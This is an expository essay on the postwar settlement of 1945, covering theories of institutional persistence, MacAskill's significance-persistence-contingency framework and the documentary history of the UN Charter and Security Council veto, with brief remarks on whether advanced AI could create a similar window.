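# The postwar settlement of 1945: why some of its institutions lasted, and whether AI could bring a similar chance

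## What was built between 1941 and 1949, and what counts as lasting

The postwar settlement of 1945 is the set of institutions, rules and norms that the victors of the Second World War put in place, mostly between 1941 and 1949. It includes the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The same governments also tried and failed to bring atomic energy under international control and to found a world trade organization.

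These years are a standard example of a window, a short period in which governments can make choices that opposition or inertia normally blocks and that are likely to last. People who work on artificial intelligence have recently begun studying them too. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar examined the founding of the UN for Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. They chose it because many people expect that arrival to lead to some kind of international agreement, and the UN's founding is one of the most prominent modern examples of how such agreements come about.

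### The sequence of events

The war killed about 60 million people. The National WWII Museum's *Deaths by Country* gives 15 million battle deaths and 45 million civilian deaths, though estimates vary widely. The Soviet Union lost about 24 million people and China 20 million, while the United Kingdom lost about 450,000 and the United States 420,000. *The early years*, a history by the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, puts the number of displaced people in Europe in May 1945 at over 40 million, not counting the 13 million ethnic Germans whom eastern European governments expelled in the following months. In China, at least 45 million people were displaced, according to the historian Peter Gatrell.

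Planning for the peace started before the United States entered the war. On 14 August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, issued the Atlantic Charter, a short statement of common principles. Its eighth paragraph looked ahead to "a wider and permanent system of general security". The United Nations traces its own Charter back to that phrase, while calling the reference incidental. On 1 January 1942 twenty-six states at war with the Axis powers signed the Declaration by United Nations, which committed them to the same principles. "United Nations" was then the name of a military alliance. According to the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*, an official history, only states that had signed the Declaration and declared war on Germany and Japan by March 1945 were invited to the founding conference.

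In the autumn of 1943 the American, British, Soviet and Chinese governments publicly committed themselves, in a joint declaration in Moscow, to founding an international security organization. Agreement on financial institutions came first, however. From 1 to 22 July 1944 delegates from forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the IMF, which was to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates, and the World Bank, which was to lend for reconstruction and development. The World History Encyclopedia notes that many people regarded governments' failure to cooperate on finance in the 1930s as one of the causes of the war.

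A few weeks later, from 21 August to 7 October, officials of the four powers worked out the main lines of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The Americans and British met first with the Soviet delegation, then separately with the Chinese. Their proposals did not settle how the Security Council would vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945 that each permanent member could veto any non-procedural decision. Roosevelt died on 12 April, but his successor, Harry Truman, kept to the planned date for the San Francisco conference. Delegates from fifty states met there from 25 April to 26 June, adopted the Charter unanimously and signed it. It came into force on 24 October 1945.

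Almost nobody at the San Francisco conference knew about the atomic bomb. It was first tested on 16 July, three weeks after the signing, and dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August. EBSCO's *Casualties of World War II* puts the toll there at 90,000 to 140,000, and at about 40,000 for Nagasaki three days later. Because governments had just finished designing the institution meant to keep the peace, they had to deal with the most dangerous technology of the period separately. The United States proposed international control under the Baruch Plan in June 1946, but the plan never took effect.

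In October 1947 twenty-three governments signed GATT, an agreement to cut tariffs that they meant as a stopgap until a proper trade organization existed. On 10 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions: the Soviet bloc, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Declaration lists rights in thirty articles, but it is not a treaty and came with no means of enforcement. It did have a basis in the UN Charter, because campaigning groups at San Francisco had got the words "human rights" and a commission on the subject into the text. Van der Merwe and Hadshar count this as one of three modest victories for those groups, who made no progress on security or the veto.

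### When the window closed

Historians give different dates for the end of this period because they disagree about when the Cold War began and because agreement ended at different times on different subjects. Agreement on atomic energy looked difficult after 1946. Historians who emphasize American policy pick 1947, the year of the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan. UNHCR dates the hardening of Cold War divisions to the end of the decade, citing the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the first Soviet atomic bomb, the creation of two German states and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, the communist victory in China and then the Korean War.

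Votes on new projects give a rough measure of how agreement narrowed. The Charter passed unanimously in 1945. The human rights declaration passed during the Berlin blockade, with the Soviet bloc abstaining. In December 1949 the General Assembly voted 36 to 5, with 11 abstentions, to create a refugee agency with a mandate of only three years. The Soviet Union had boycotted many of the negotiations. By then governments could still found a worldwide institution, but it was a small one, and one of the main victors objected. The window for the Soviet Union and the West to build something important together had probably closed by 1947. A majority could still add to the settlement until about 1949, and building within the Western bloc went on for years.

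### Four meanings of "lasting"

Much of what these governments built is still there eighty years on. Whether it has lasted depends on what one counts.

Legal survival is the easiest thing to count. It means that an organization continues to exist in law and shows at least some activity. The most widely used dataset of intergovernmental organizations lists 534 founded since 1815, of which 200 have ended. Its compilers record a body as dead if it has fewer than three members, has held no plenary meeting for ten years, or has no working secretariat. But when Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) compared that dataset with another in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, they found that the two record different fates for a fifth of the organizations that ended. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, appears as "replaced" in one and "dead" in the other.

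Vitality is a stricter test than survival. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, counts an organization as alive if it holds at least one internal meeting a year and makes some progress on its mandate. An organization that keeps its offices open but makes hardly any progress is a zombie. In a sample of international economic organizations since 1950, Gray found about 52 per cent alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead. Counting only survival misses this difference. For example, the members of the Arab Maghreb Union went eighteen years without a full meeting, but a standard dataset records it as existing throughout.

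Gray (2026) points out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that low activity need not mean failure, since an organization that keeps meeting can preserve legal authority and experience that its members may want later. A body that is busy with work its founders never asked of it is also hard to classify, and Gray's examples include the IMF.

Another test of whether an institution has lasted is whether states obey its rules. Membership is poor evidence of this. Gray cites research finding that states readily join organizations and then fail to comply, and other research arguing that states join mainly where the rules match what they would have done anyway. If that argument is right, even perfect compliance would be little evidence that the rules changed what states did.

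An organization can end while others carry on its function. Dijkstra and colleagues took 26 major organizations that had ended and scored what each passed to a successor on two scales. One covered functions, structure and legal provisions, and the other covered property, staff and other assets. Nine organizations had full replacements, twelve had partial ones, and five, including the Warsaw Pact, disappeared entirely. The UN Charter does not mention the League, yet the UN took over the League's palace in Geneva and about 200 of its officials. The researchers chose large organizations partly because these were the most likely to have successors, so the finding that 21 out of 26 had one cannot be generalized to minor organizations.

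Refugee relief after the war shows how much these meanings can differ. In November 1943 the Allies, including the Soviet Union, founded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA). The agreements at Yalta and Potsdam provided for the speedy return of Soviet citizens, and the Allies complied. According to UNHCR, UNRRA helped to send home some seven million people between May and September 1945. About two million Soviet citizens returned in this period, many of them against their wishes, and many of those ended up in labour camps. Obedience to the rule on returns was therefore high, even though the rule soon ended. By 1946 East and West were quarrelling over whether people who refused to go home should receive any help, and the United States, which paid 70 per cent of UNRRA's costs, declined to fund it beyond 1947.

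The replacement was the International Refugee Organization. Its constitution still made encouraging early return the main objective, but the General Assembly had declared that nobody with valid objections should have to go. In practice the organization mostly resettled people, helping more than a million to settle somewhere new and 73,000 to return. It was vigorous, but it closed in February 1952 with hundreds of thousands of people still displaced.

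UNHCR started work in 1951 on its three-year mandate, and had been growing for half a century when it published *State of the World's Refugees* (2000). Two of these three bodies had legally ceased to exist within nine years of UNRRA's founding, but their function has lasted, because international help for refugees has continued without a break since 1943.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

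How long a state of affairs lasts, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls its persistence, is one of three things he considers in judging how much a choice matters over the long run. The others are significance (how much difference the state of affairs makes while it lasts) and contingency (whether it would have come about anyway). In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), part of a critical series on the book, calls "early plasticity, later rigidity" one of its contentious premises.

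MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, make this exact. Take some feature of the world and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given the event, and let ΔV and ΔT be the changes the event makes to each. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

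Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the difference the event made. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world security organization lasts eighty years, and that if the San Francisco conference had collapsed in 1945, governments would have founded something similar twenty years later. Persistence is eighty years, but contingency is 20/80, or a quarter, so the conference accounts for twenty years of the organization's work instead of eighty.

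Those twenty years need not be average ones. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature would be present only in the second and third periods, for a total of 6. With the event, it is present in all four, for a total of 15. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average over the two added periods. Their product is 9, the difference between the two totals. For the UN, the added years would be 1945 to 1965, which include the Cuban missile crisis. If the organization did any good in such moments, going without it in those years would have lost more value than going without it in average ones.

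Whether a feature looks contingent also depends on how one describes it. A world organization with a great-power veto looks hard to avoid, because the US Congress insisted on a veto and the Soviet Union would have wanted one to match. A Security Council with France as a permanent member looks much more like an accident. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute France's seat largely to Churchill, and add that France had to be persuaded to take it. These are first guesses, based on about twenty hours of reading, but they show why it makes little sense to ask whether the settlement as a whole was contingent.

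MacAskill thinks moral and political change is generally more contingent than technological change. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Will MacAskill*, he says that few modern inventions would have arrived more than a few decades late without their inventors, whereas if the Nazis had won the war, people today might see their victory as moral progress. Much of the contingency in the human rights declaration therefore lies in who won the war, before diplomats began drafting it.

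In the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) doubts that any of the book's historical examples clearly meets all three criteria. Even if the early abolitionists brought forward the end of slavery by 300 years, which Plant considers generous, that is very little on the scale of a million years. This seems a fair objection to the book, but it has less force for the postwar settlement, because a gain of twenty or thirty years while two hostile powers were learning to live with nuclear weapons could matter a great deal.

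In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill addresses the worry that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. He argues that past institutions drifted because their founders died and could not bind their successors. Advanced AI could remove that limit, for instance if two countries built AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. If so, a future settlement might last longer than the one made in 1945, and its mistakes would be harder to undo.

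Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about the settlement. Theories of why great wars produce institutions suggest mechanisms to look for, but a plausible mechanism may not have operated. Minutes, drafts and memoirs record what governments wanted and what they would have refused, so they are the best source on how things might have gone differently. Histories of particular provisions and organizations are good on vitality and on how an organization's job changes over time. Comparing 1945 with the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1989–91 can suggest what was unusual about it, but four cases that differ in dozens of ways cannot prove much. Statistical studies cover hundreds of organizations but mostly measure legal survival. Studies of war, conquest, nuclear use and trade come closest to measuring obedience. Their main difficulty is that so much else changed in 1945, above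 all because nuclear weapons arrived.

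## Theories of why great wars produce institutions and why some persist

A theory of the postwar settlement has to explain both why governments created so many institutions in a few years and why many of them still exist. Most theories explain one better than the other.

It is easier to explain why institutions emerge after great wars than why some of them last. A great war wrecks the existing rules and leaves one or a few states much stronger than the rest. Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that states then have the opportunity and incentive to fight over new rules. The book lists 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as such moments.

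### Windows and near misses

Political scientists call such a moment a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* defines one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade can count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year. The years 1941 to 1949 are clearly short by this standard, since several of the institutions are about eighty years old.

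It is harder to show that choices mattered more than usual. Sudden change can also come from a pressure that builds for decades and then crosses a threshold. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point, because the result was becoming steadily more probable whatever anyone decided. If the growth of American power and the failure of the League had made a new world organization nearly certain by 1945, the San Francisco conference was closer to a tipping point, and its contingency, in MacAskill's sense, was low.

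Capoccia and Kelemen count an episode as a juncture even if leaders seriously considered changing an institution, could have done so, and then went back to the old arrangement. The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy is an obvious candidate for such a near miss. Researchers who study only the successes will misjudge what made them succeed. A juncture for one institution may also leave related institutions unchanged, which fits the fact that agreement on different parts of the postwar settlement ended at different times.

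The idea can become circular if a period gets the label because its results lasted. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a related criticism, that this literature has no theory of causality, so it is hard to know what calling an event "critical" means. As a remedy, Capoccia and Kelemen propose reconstructing the decisions step by step and asking which alternatives the people involved could really have chosen.

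### Why an early choice becomes expensive to reverse

The usual explanation for why institutions persist after the window for change closes is increasing returns, meaning that the more people adopt an arrangement, the more each of them gains by keeping it. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Capoccia and Kelemen quote, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no rule says which side to drive on. Each driver does better on the side that most others use, so if one side gets ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving on it.

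Capoccia and Kelemen object that politics seldom works by chance in this way, and the history of traffic rules supports them. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it to the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. Those countries still drive on the right, two centuries after his defeat. They adopted the rule because of French power, and increasing returns kept it in place after that power was gone. A settlement written by the victors of a war could last for similar reasons.

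Paul Pierson did the most to bring this argument into political science. Founding an institution takes money and effort that nobody wants to spend twice. Officials learn its procedures, each member's participation makes it more useful to the others, and people make plans that assume it will last. An exporter that builds a factory because tariffs are low then lobbies to keep them low. If this is right, leaving an institution should get harder as it ages. But low tariffs also hurt some people, and if those people grow in number and organize, the institution gradually undermines its own support.

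Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) makes a narrower argument about states. Governments find it hard to negotiate every deal from scratch, and they worry that others will cheat. An institution gives them standing procedures and information about one another. Founding one often takes a dominant state, or hegemon, that is willing to bear the initial cost, but maintaining it takes fewer resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institution costs 100 to found and 5 a year to run, and brings its members 8 a year. Over twenty years the members would gain 60 after running costs, which is too little to justify founding it. Once it exists, however, they have no reason to close it, because it leaves them 3 better off each year. Keohane therefore expects institutions to survive the decline of the state that founded them, as long as the problem they deal with remains.

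### Clauses and careers

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states shape institutions to fit the problems they face. States should want flexible rules when the future is uncertain. An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation in an emergency, a withdrawal clause lets it leave after giving notice, and an amendment clause lets members change the rules together. Such clauses should help an institution survive, because a member in trouble can use them instead of breaking the rules.

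This is hard to reconcile with the theory of increasing returns. If institutions last because they are hard to leave, a withdrawal clause should weaken them by making exit easier. But governments may join, and commit more, because they know they can leave. Statistical studies can help decide between these two views, at least for institutions' legal survival.

Organizational sociologists attribute persistence to staff, who have careers, expertise and budgets to protect, so they lobby for their organization and look for new work when the old work runs out. The American charity now called March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio, and turned to birth defects in 1958 after a vaccine had removed much of its original purpose. The theory predicts that organizations with large staffs will outlive those with small ones, and that some will outlive their function. It gives little indication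 of whether the survivors will do anything useful.

### Institutions as a reflection of power

Realists, who hold that power mainly drives relations between states, doubt that institutions have much influence of their own. In Robert Gilpin's version, which Ikenberry summarizes, an international order reflects the distribution of power at the time of its founding. Power then shifts while the rules stay the same, until a major war settles which state is strongest and the winner writes new rules. Gilpin allows that prestige and shared values help a dominant state to govern, but his theory still implies that institutions will decay or change hands as their founder weakens.

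Realism explains the timing of settlements well, but it has a worse record on whether institutions last. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer argued that Europe would become less stable once the Cold War ended, and balance-of-power theory led people to expect that NATO would weaken without a Soviet threat. Instead, the alliance survived and took in new members. Ikenberry's earlier article *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* is about the failure of such forecasts. Some realists replied that the United States had become too strong for anyone to balance against, and others that it was using its resources to keep allies content. Either could be true. The first reply also implies that the institutions should start to weaken when the American lead narrows.

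### A leader that ties its own hands

Ikenberry's theory tries to explain both why institutions are founded and why they persist. A state that wins a great war suddenly gains power over other states. It can dominate them, go home and abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. The third option is attractive because it can keep benefiting the winner after its advantage has shrunk. But weaker states will not cooperate if they expect the leader to dominate or abandon them later.

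The leading state can address this problem by joining institutions that limit what it can do, make its behaviour more predictable and give weaker members a say. In return, those members accept rules that suit the leader and agree to keep following them. Ikenberry describes this as lowering the "returns to power". In a constitutional democracy, the party that wins an election cannot use its victory to win every later one, so the losers can safely accept defeat. An international order can offer a little of the same protection.

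Such a bargain is more likely when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. A larger gap lets the leading state give up more now in return for later benefits, and it makes the other states want protection more. Democracies make more credible promises because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. Ikenberry thinks both conditions were stronger in 1945 than in 1815 or 1919. His argument is mainly about relations among the industrial democracies, so it covers the IMF, GATT and NATO better than the UN, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The argument doesn't depend on the leading state being generous. Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock others in while keeping its own commitments as few as it could.

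In a review of Ikenberry's book, the historian Alex Roland called its institutionalist argument that victors seek order through a balance of power, hegemony or constitutional rules "hardly original". He also read its praise of low returns to power as a restatement of the old liberal criticism of realism, that might should not make right. This reading seems to understate the theory, because the liberal criticism is about what states ought to do, whereas Ikenberry gives the strongest state a self-interested reason to do it.

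### The bargain in numbers

Ikenberry asks why weaker states that expect the leader to decline don't wait for a better deal. To use invented numbers, suppose the leader and the other states have 100 units of value to divide in each of two periods, and the leader is strong in the first and weaker in the second. Without rules, they lose 10 units to conflict in each period, and power determines how they divide the remaining 90.

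| | Leader: first period | Leader: second period | Leader: total | Others: first period | Others: second period | Others: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 65 | 30 | 95 | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| With rules | 52 | 52 | 104 | 48 | 48 | 96 |

Both sides do better with rules. The leader gives up 13 in the first period and gains 22 in the second. The others gain 23 in the first period and give up 12 in the second, so waiting is a poor strategy for them.

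By the second period, the others have already collected their early gains, and they could get 60 by leaving but only 48 by staying. The order holds only if leaving would bring them further losses of more than 12, beyond the losses to conflict already in the table.

The leader can foresee this. If the others are sure to leave, it gets 52 and then 30, a total of 82, which is less than the 95 it would get by dominating from the start. If it thinks they will stay with probability *p*, it expects 82 + 22*p*, which exceeds 95 only when *p* is above 13/22, or about 59 per cent. Doubts about whether the rules will last can therefore prevent anyone from adopting them.

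Increasing returns are one possible source of the missing 12. If firms, ministries and armies have spent the first period adapting to the rules, leaving will be expensive. A common enemy could also supply it, because if leaving meant facing the Soviet Union alone, the others might stay even in institutions that added nothing themselves.

Flexible rules are another solution. Suppose the agreement gives the leader 60 and the others 40 in the first period, then 39 and 61 in the second. The leader's total is 99 and the others' is 101, so both still do better than they would without rules. In the second period the others get 61 by staying and 60 by leaving, so the order no longer depends on making it hard to leave. But the leader would prefer the 104 it gets from the rigid version. A victor that feels sure the others will be unable to leave therefore has a reason to make its rules hard to amend.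 If it has misjudged them, the order breaks down because the rules are too rigid.

### How much did the rules bind the United States?

The most direct objection to the theory is that the leading state never really bound itself. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) praised Ikenberry's account of restraint after victory but doubted that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon. Trachtenberg's *The “Rules-Based International Order”* (2025) later argued the objection in detail, largely from diplomatic history.

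Trachtenberg accepts the theory's claim that NATO eased the fear of abandonment by making the American commitment to Europe more solid than a unilateral promise would have been. He does not accept that it also eased the fear of domination. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, American officials planned with Britain and France through a body outside NATO, and were prepared to act alone if those allies held back. The United States had also set up its own military command in Europe, partly so that it could act alone.

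European governments sometimes stopped American plans. In late 1950 they resisted pressure for rapid West German rearmament, and in 1954 France refused to ratify the treaty for a European Defence Community, which the Eisenhower administration badly wanted. Yet West Germany did the most to block the 1950 plan, though it was not in NATO and not yet fully independent. Trachtenberg concludes that Washington gave way because it needed these countries against the Soviet Union. On this view, the restraint on Washington that Ikenberry attributes to institutions came from these countries' political weight.

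These cases weaken the claim that NATO's rules restrained the United States in matters of war, but they do less damage to the wider theory, which also covers trade and money. On money, Trachtenberg argues that the Bretton Woods system worked as designed only from the end of 1958, and was in crisis almost from then until it collapsed in 1971. This is a serious objection to treating fixed exchange rates as the foundation of postwar growth, but it does not explain why the IMF outlived them.

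Another objection is that the Soviet threat held the Western order together. President Charles de Gaulle of France thought the Americans were in Europe because they could not let Moscow take it, and that Europeans therefore owed them nothing. Trachtenberg adds that the wider peace depended on an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, which came from respect for a rival's power and interests and had little to do with liberal institutions.

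Ikenberry concedes that the theory is hard to judge on evidence from the Cold War, because either institutions or a common enemy could explain the cooperation before 1989. He therefore relies on the years after the threat disappeared, when relations among the United States, western Europe and Japan stayed open and cooperative.

This counts against the view that only the Soviet threat mattered. It is a weaker test of whether the order can outlast its leader's peak, because the American lead grew after 1991. By Ikenberry's own account, the United States was then further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. In the example's terms, the 1990s were more like another first period than like the second.

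A better test has come since, though not in the form the theory would suggest. In the example, rising states are tempted to leave while the declining leader holds to the rules. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) already weighed the book against the Iraq War, the rise of China and what it calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry agreed with Keith Maben that a collapse had become more likely, since the administration was now deliberately trying to dismantle the system. China, on the other hand, still wanted the multilateral trading system to continue, if only because it depends on exports.

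Ikenberry replies to the pessimists that these institutions are "very hard to kill". The United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress. Canada, Japan, Australia and others have their own reasons to keep the institutions going, and a later American administration could rejoin them. But Ikenberry also says that a president can hollow out NATO without leaving it. His argument therefore mostly supports the institutions' survival, while the original theory promised something closer to vitality. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) similarly forecasts overlapping regional orders with weakened universal bodies at the centre, rather than outright collapse.

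### Does plasticity give way to rigidity?

Increasing returns and Ikenberry's lock-in both imply that early choices matter most. MacAskill applies the same idea to society as a whole, comparing it to molten glass that may shatter before it sets. Crooked Timber separates three premises: that society is plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to run from plasticity to rigidity. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the third.

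For the formal rules of a single institution, the third premise often looks right. The US Constitution had eleven amendments by 1795 and has gained only one since 1971. But a large enough shock made rules that had looked fixed for two generations changeable again. The Constitution gained no amendments from 1804 until 1865, then three within about five years at the end of a civil war. It later gained four more between 1913 and 1920.

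Theories of critical junctures describe long stable periods separated by short breaks. The history of the international order fits this pattern, since great wars have repeatedly reopened it. That history is hard to reconcile with the view that the order settles only once.

Institutions also change while their rules stay the same. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge rival accounts of gradual change: layering, in which governments add new bodies on top of old ones; conversion, in which they put an old body to a new use; and drift, in which they leave a rule alone while changing circumstances alter its effect. The founding itself may also be less concentrated in time than the metaphor suggests. Trachtenberg notes that Ikenberry's later books put less weight on the postwar moment and describe a "rolling" process of order-building.

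There is also selection bias, because people remember the early choices that lasted, such as the permanent seats on the Security Council, and forget UNRRA, which was equally a product of that period but was gone within a few years. The claim that early choices persist therefore holds up fairly well for formal rules that are hard to amend. It is weaker for what organizations do, and weaker still for whole international orders, which have so far resisted change only until the next great shock. MacAskill's suggestion that advanced AI could change this cannot be tested against the record since 1815.

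### Predictions

The theories overlap, and an institution can last for several reasons at once. They still differ in what they lead one to expect.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical junctures | Leaders had real alternatives during the window and fewer afterwards | Drafts and minutes show one workable option throughout |
| Increasing returns | Leaving gets costlier, and endings rarer, as an institution ages | Old institutions end as often as young ones |
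| Keohane | Institutions outlive their founder's dominance while the problem remains | They fail when the founder declines, though members still need them |
| Rational design | Escape, withdrawal and amendment clauses help survival | Flexible institutions end sooner than similar rigid ones |
| Organizational sociology | Bodies with large staffs survive and find new tasks | Staff size makes no difference |
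| Realism | Institutions weaken or change hands when power shifts | They keep constraining states after a large shift |
| Ikenberry | Binding rules among democracies restrain the leader and outlast its peak | The leader ignores the rules freely, or members leave once it weakens |
| Early plasticity, later rigidity | Most change comes early and later reform fails | Major reform keeps happening long after the founding |

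## How the UN Charter was written: the documentary record

If 1945 was a critical juncture for the United Nations, the people who wrote its Charter must have had alternatives they could have chosen. Historians can check this unusually well because the American and British governments kept their drafts, minutes and cables and later opened them to researchers. Stephen Schlesinger's *Act of Creation* (2003) is the best-known history of the American side. Ehrhardt's *Delivering on Ideas* reconstructs the British Foreign Office's planning from its files. Van der Merwe and Hadshar drew mainly on Schlesinger and on Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, and some of their claims need correcting against the documents.

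### American drafts

Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning for a world organization in 1939. The work stalled, then resumed early in 1942, when a special subcommittee took it up. The subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, as van der Merwe and Hadshar report, and sent Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943.

Pasvolsky's superiors disagreed about what to build. Sumner Welles, the under secretary, wanted to spread authority among regional blocs, while Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, wanted one central body, like the League but stronger. Welles had to resign in August 1943 because a sexual scandal was about to become public. After that, as James notes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), Pasvolsky's drafts all described a single organization.

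Hull sent Roosevelt the most important of these drafts on 29 December 1943. The text survives in the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*. A small group had written the draft in ten meetings that month, and Roosevelt initialled it "OK FDR" the following February. It already outlined most of the later UN: a small Executive Council with the power to use force, a General Assembly of all members, an international court, and agencies for economic and social work and for trusteeship. Hull told Roosevelt that the whole plan assumed the four major powers would feel morally bound not to go to war with one another.

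Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that this draft already included a veto for the four powers, but only as one of two options. Under the first, the Council would need the votes of all four permanent members to enforce a decision or act against an aggressor. Under the second, it would need three of the four, and in one version a permanent member that had voted against a decision would still have to treat it as binding. Both options would disregard the vote of any state directly involved in the dispute. So at the end of 1943, American planners were still considering a Council that could overrule the United States. Roosevelt's initials show general approval of the plan, but not which option he preferred.

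### British papers

In London most of the work fell to Gladwyn Jebb, who ran the Foreign Office's Economic and Reconstruction Department, and Charles Webster, a historian of nineteenth-century diplomacy. Jebb wanted a world organization mainly to preserve British power, while Webster hoped it would be a step towards a world state. They could still write plans together because both thought the organization would work only if the great powers led it and stayed on good terms.

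In March and April 1944 the department drafted five memoranda, which some officials called the World Order Papers. Webster partly blamed the League's failure on Article X of its Covenant, a guarantee of every member's territory that governments had declined to honour. He wanted the great powers to decide case by case when to act. Jebb proposed a Military Staff Committee to direct national forces set aside by members. Both ideas were included in the Charter.

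Churchill took little interest in planning the UN. On 7 July 1944 he walked out of a War Cabinet meeting just before it reached the subject, saying he was "rather lukewarm" about it, and the remaining ministers quickly backed the papers. When the cabinet approved the delegation's instructions in August, he joked that it had settled the future of the world in 25 minutes.

Ehrhardt found that American and British officials held surprisingly similar views before they formally exchanged any plans. Both wanted an assembly, a court and a council led by the same four powers. This is good evidence that the general outline was close to inevitable, though the two teams were not fully independent. Jebb had visited the United States twice in 1943, both sides were trying to repair the League, and the British deliberately stayed close to American ideas because they badly wanted the United States to join.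 The British also let the Americans take much of the credit, so accounts that treat the Charter as an American creation partly reflect British tactics.

Historians still disagree about British motives. In *A Positive Peace*, Vickery (2022) uses archival evidence to challenge the view that Britain was simply pursuing traditional power politics.

### The veto before San Francisco

The League required unanimity on most questions, so every state on its Council had a veto. The Charter took the veto away from most countries. Van der Merwe and Hadshar are therefore wrong that Congress rejected the League for lacking a veto. Senators objected mainly to Article X, which seemed to commit the United States to defending other countries' borders.

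By 1944 the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto on most matters. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should be able to vote on a dispute it was involved in.

| Date | Proposal | Votes needed for enforcement | Could a permanent member vote on its own dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1943 | American draft | All four permanent members, or three of the four | No |
| August 1944 | British position | Two-thirds of the Council, including every great power | No |
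| September 1944 | Soviet position | Every permanent member | Yes |
| February 1945 | Yalta formula | Seven of eleven members, including every permanent member | Yes on enforcement, no on peaceful settlement |

The Soviet Union had good reason to hold out. The League had expelled it for invading Finland, and it expected to have no friends on the new Council. The United States and Britain expected to have many, so they risked less by giving up their votes. On 13 September 1944, at Dumbarton Oaks, the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected a compromise that officials of the three governments had worked out, and the conference left the question open.

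American leaders were less firm on the point than their drafts suggest. Ehrhardt writes that Alexander Cadogan, the head of the British delegation, had at first opposed both the Americans and the Soviets on it. In January 1945 Roosevelt told officials he was worried that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. At Yalta a month later, Churchill leaned towards the Soviet position, and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, disagreed with him in front of the Americans.

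The Americans presented a compromise on 6 February, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, welcomed it the next day. Under the compromise, any Council member involved in a dispute has to abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it peacefully, but every permanent member can vote on sanctions or military action, including one accused of aggression. If a permanent member threatens its neighbour, the Council can recommend a settlement without that member's vote, provided that no other permanent member objects, but the member can veto any punishment for ignoring the recommendation. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* reproduces the American paper, whose wording is very close to what became Article 27 of the Charter.

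Ehrhardt thinks this compromise saved the organization, and traces it to a suggestion that Jebb, a middle-ranking British official, made at Dumbarton Oaks. British officials let Roosevelt present the idea as his own, hoping this would strengthen American support. Some caution is sensible, since officials tend to overstate their contributions in their own files.

### What the smaller states fought for

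At San Francisco the four sponsoring governments settled their own amendments in private meetings. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Second Four-Power Consultative Meeting on Charter Proposals* (1945) records one of these meetings. Other delegations proposed hundreds more amendments. Many of these delegations thought that permanent seats and vetoes contradicted the "sovereign equality" that the great powers had promised in 1943.

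The smaller states also had trouble finding out what the veto covered. On 17 May New Zealand asked the sponsors to explain which decisions it affected. According to the Australian delegates' report home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), only Britain answered, and its delegate, Cadogan, would give only his personal opinion that a veto could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute. Five days later the smaller states submitted a list of 23 questions.

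The sponsors then disagreed among themselves. On 1 June the Soviet government announced that the Council needed unanimity even to discuss a dispute. Harry Hopkins, a former aide of Roosevelt's whom Stalin trusted, was in Moscow for talks on Poland and raised the matter on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what the argument was about, called it insignificant and accepted the American position. Gromyko signalled his agreement in San Francisco the next day. James suspects that Stalin was willing to concede because he had already got his way on Poland.

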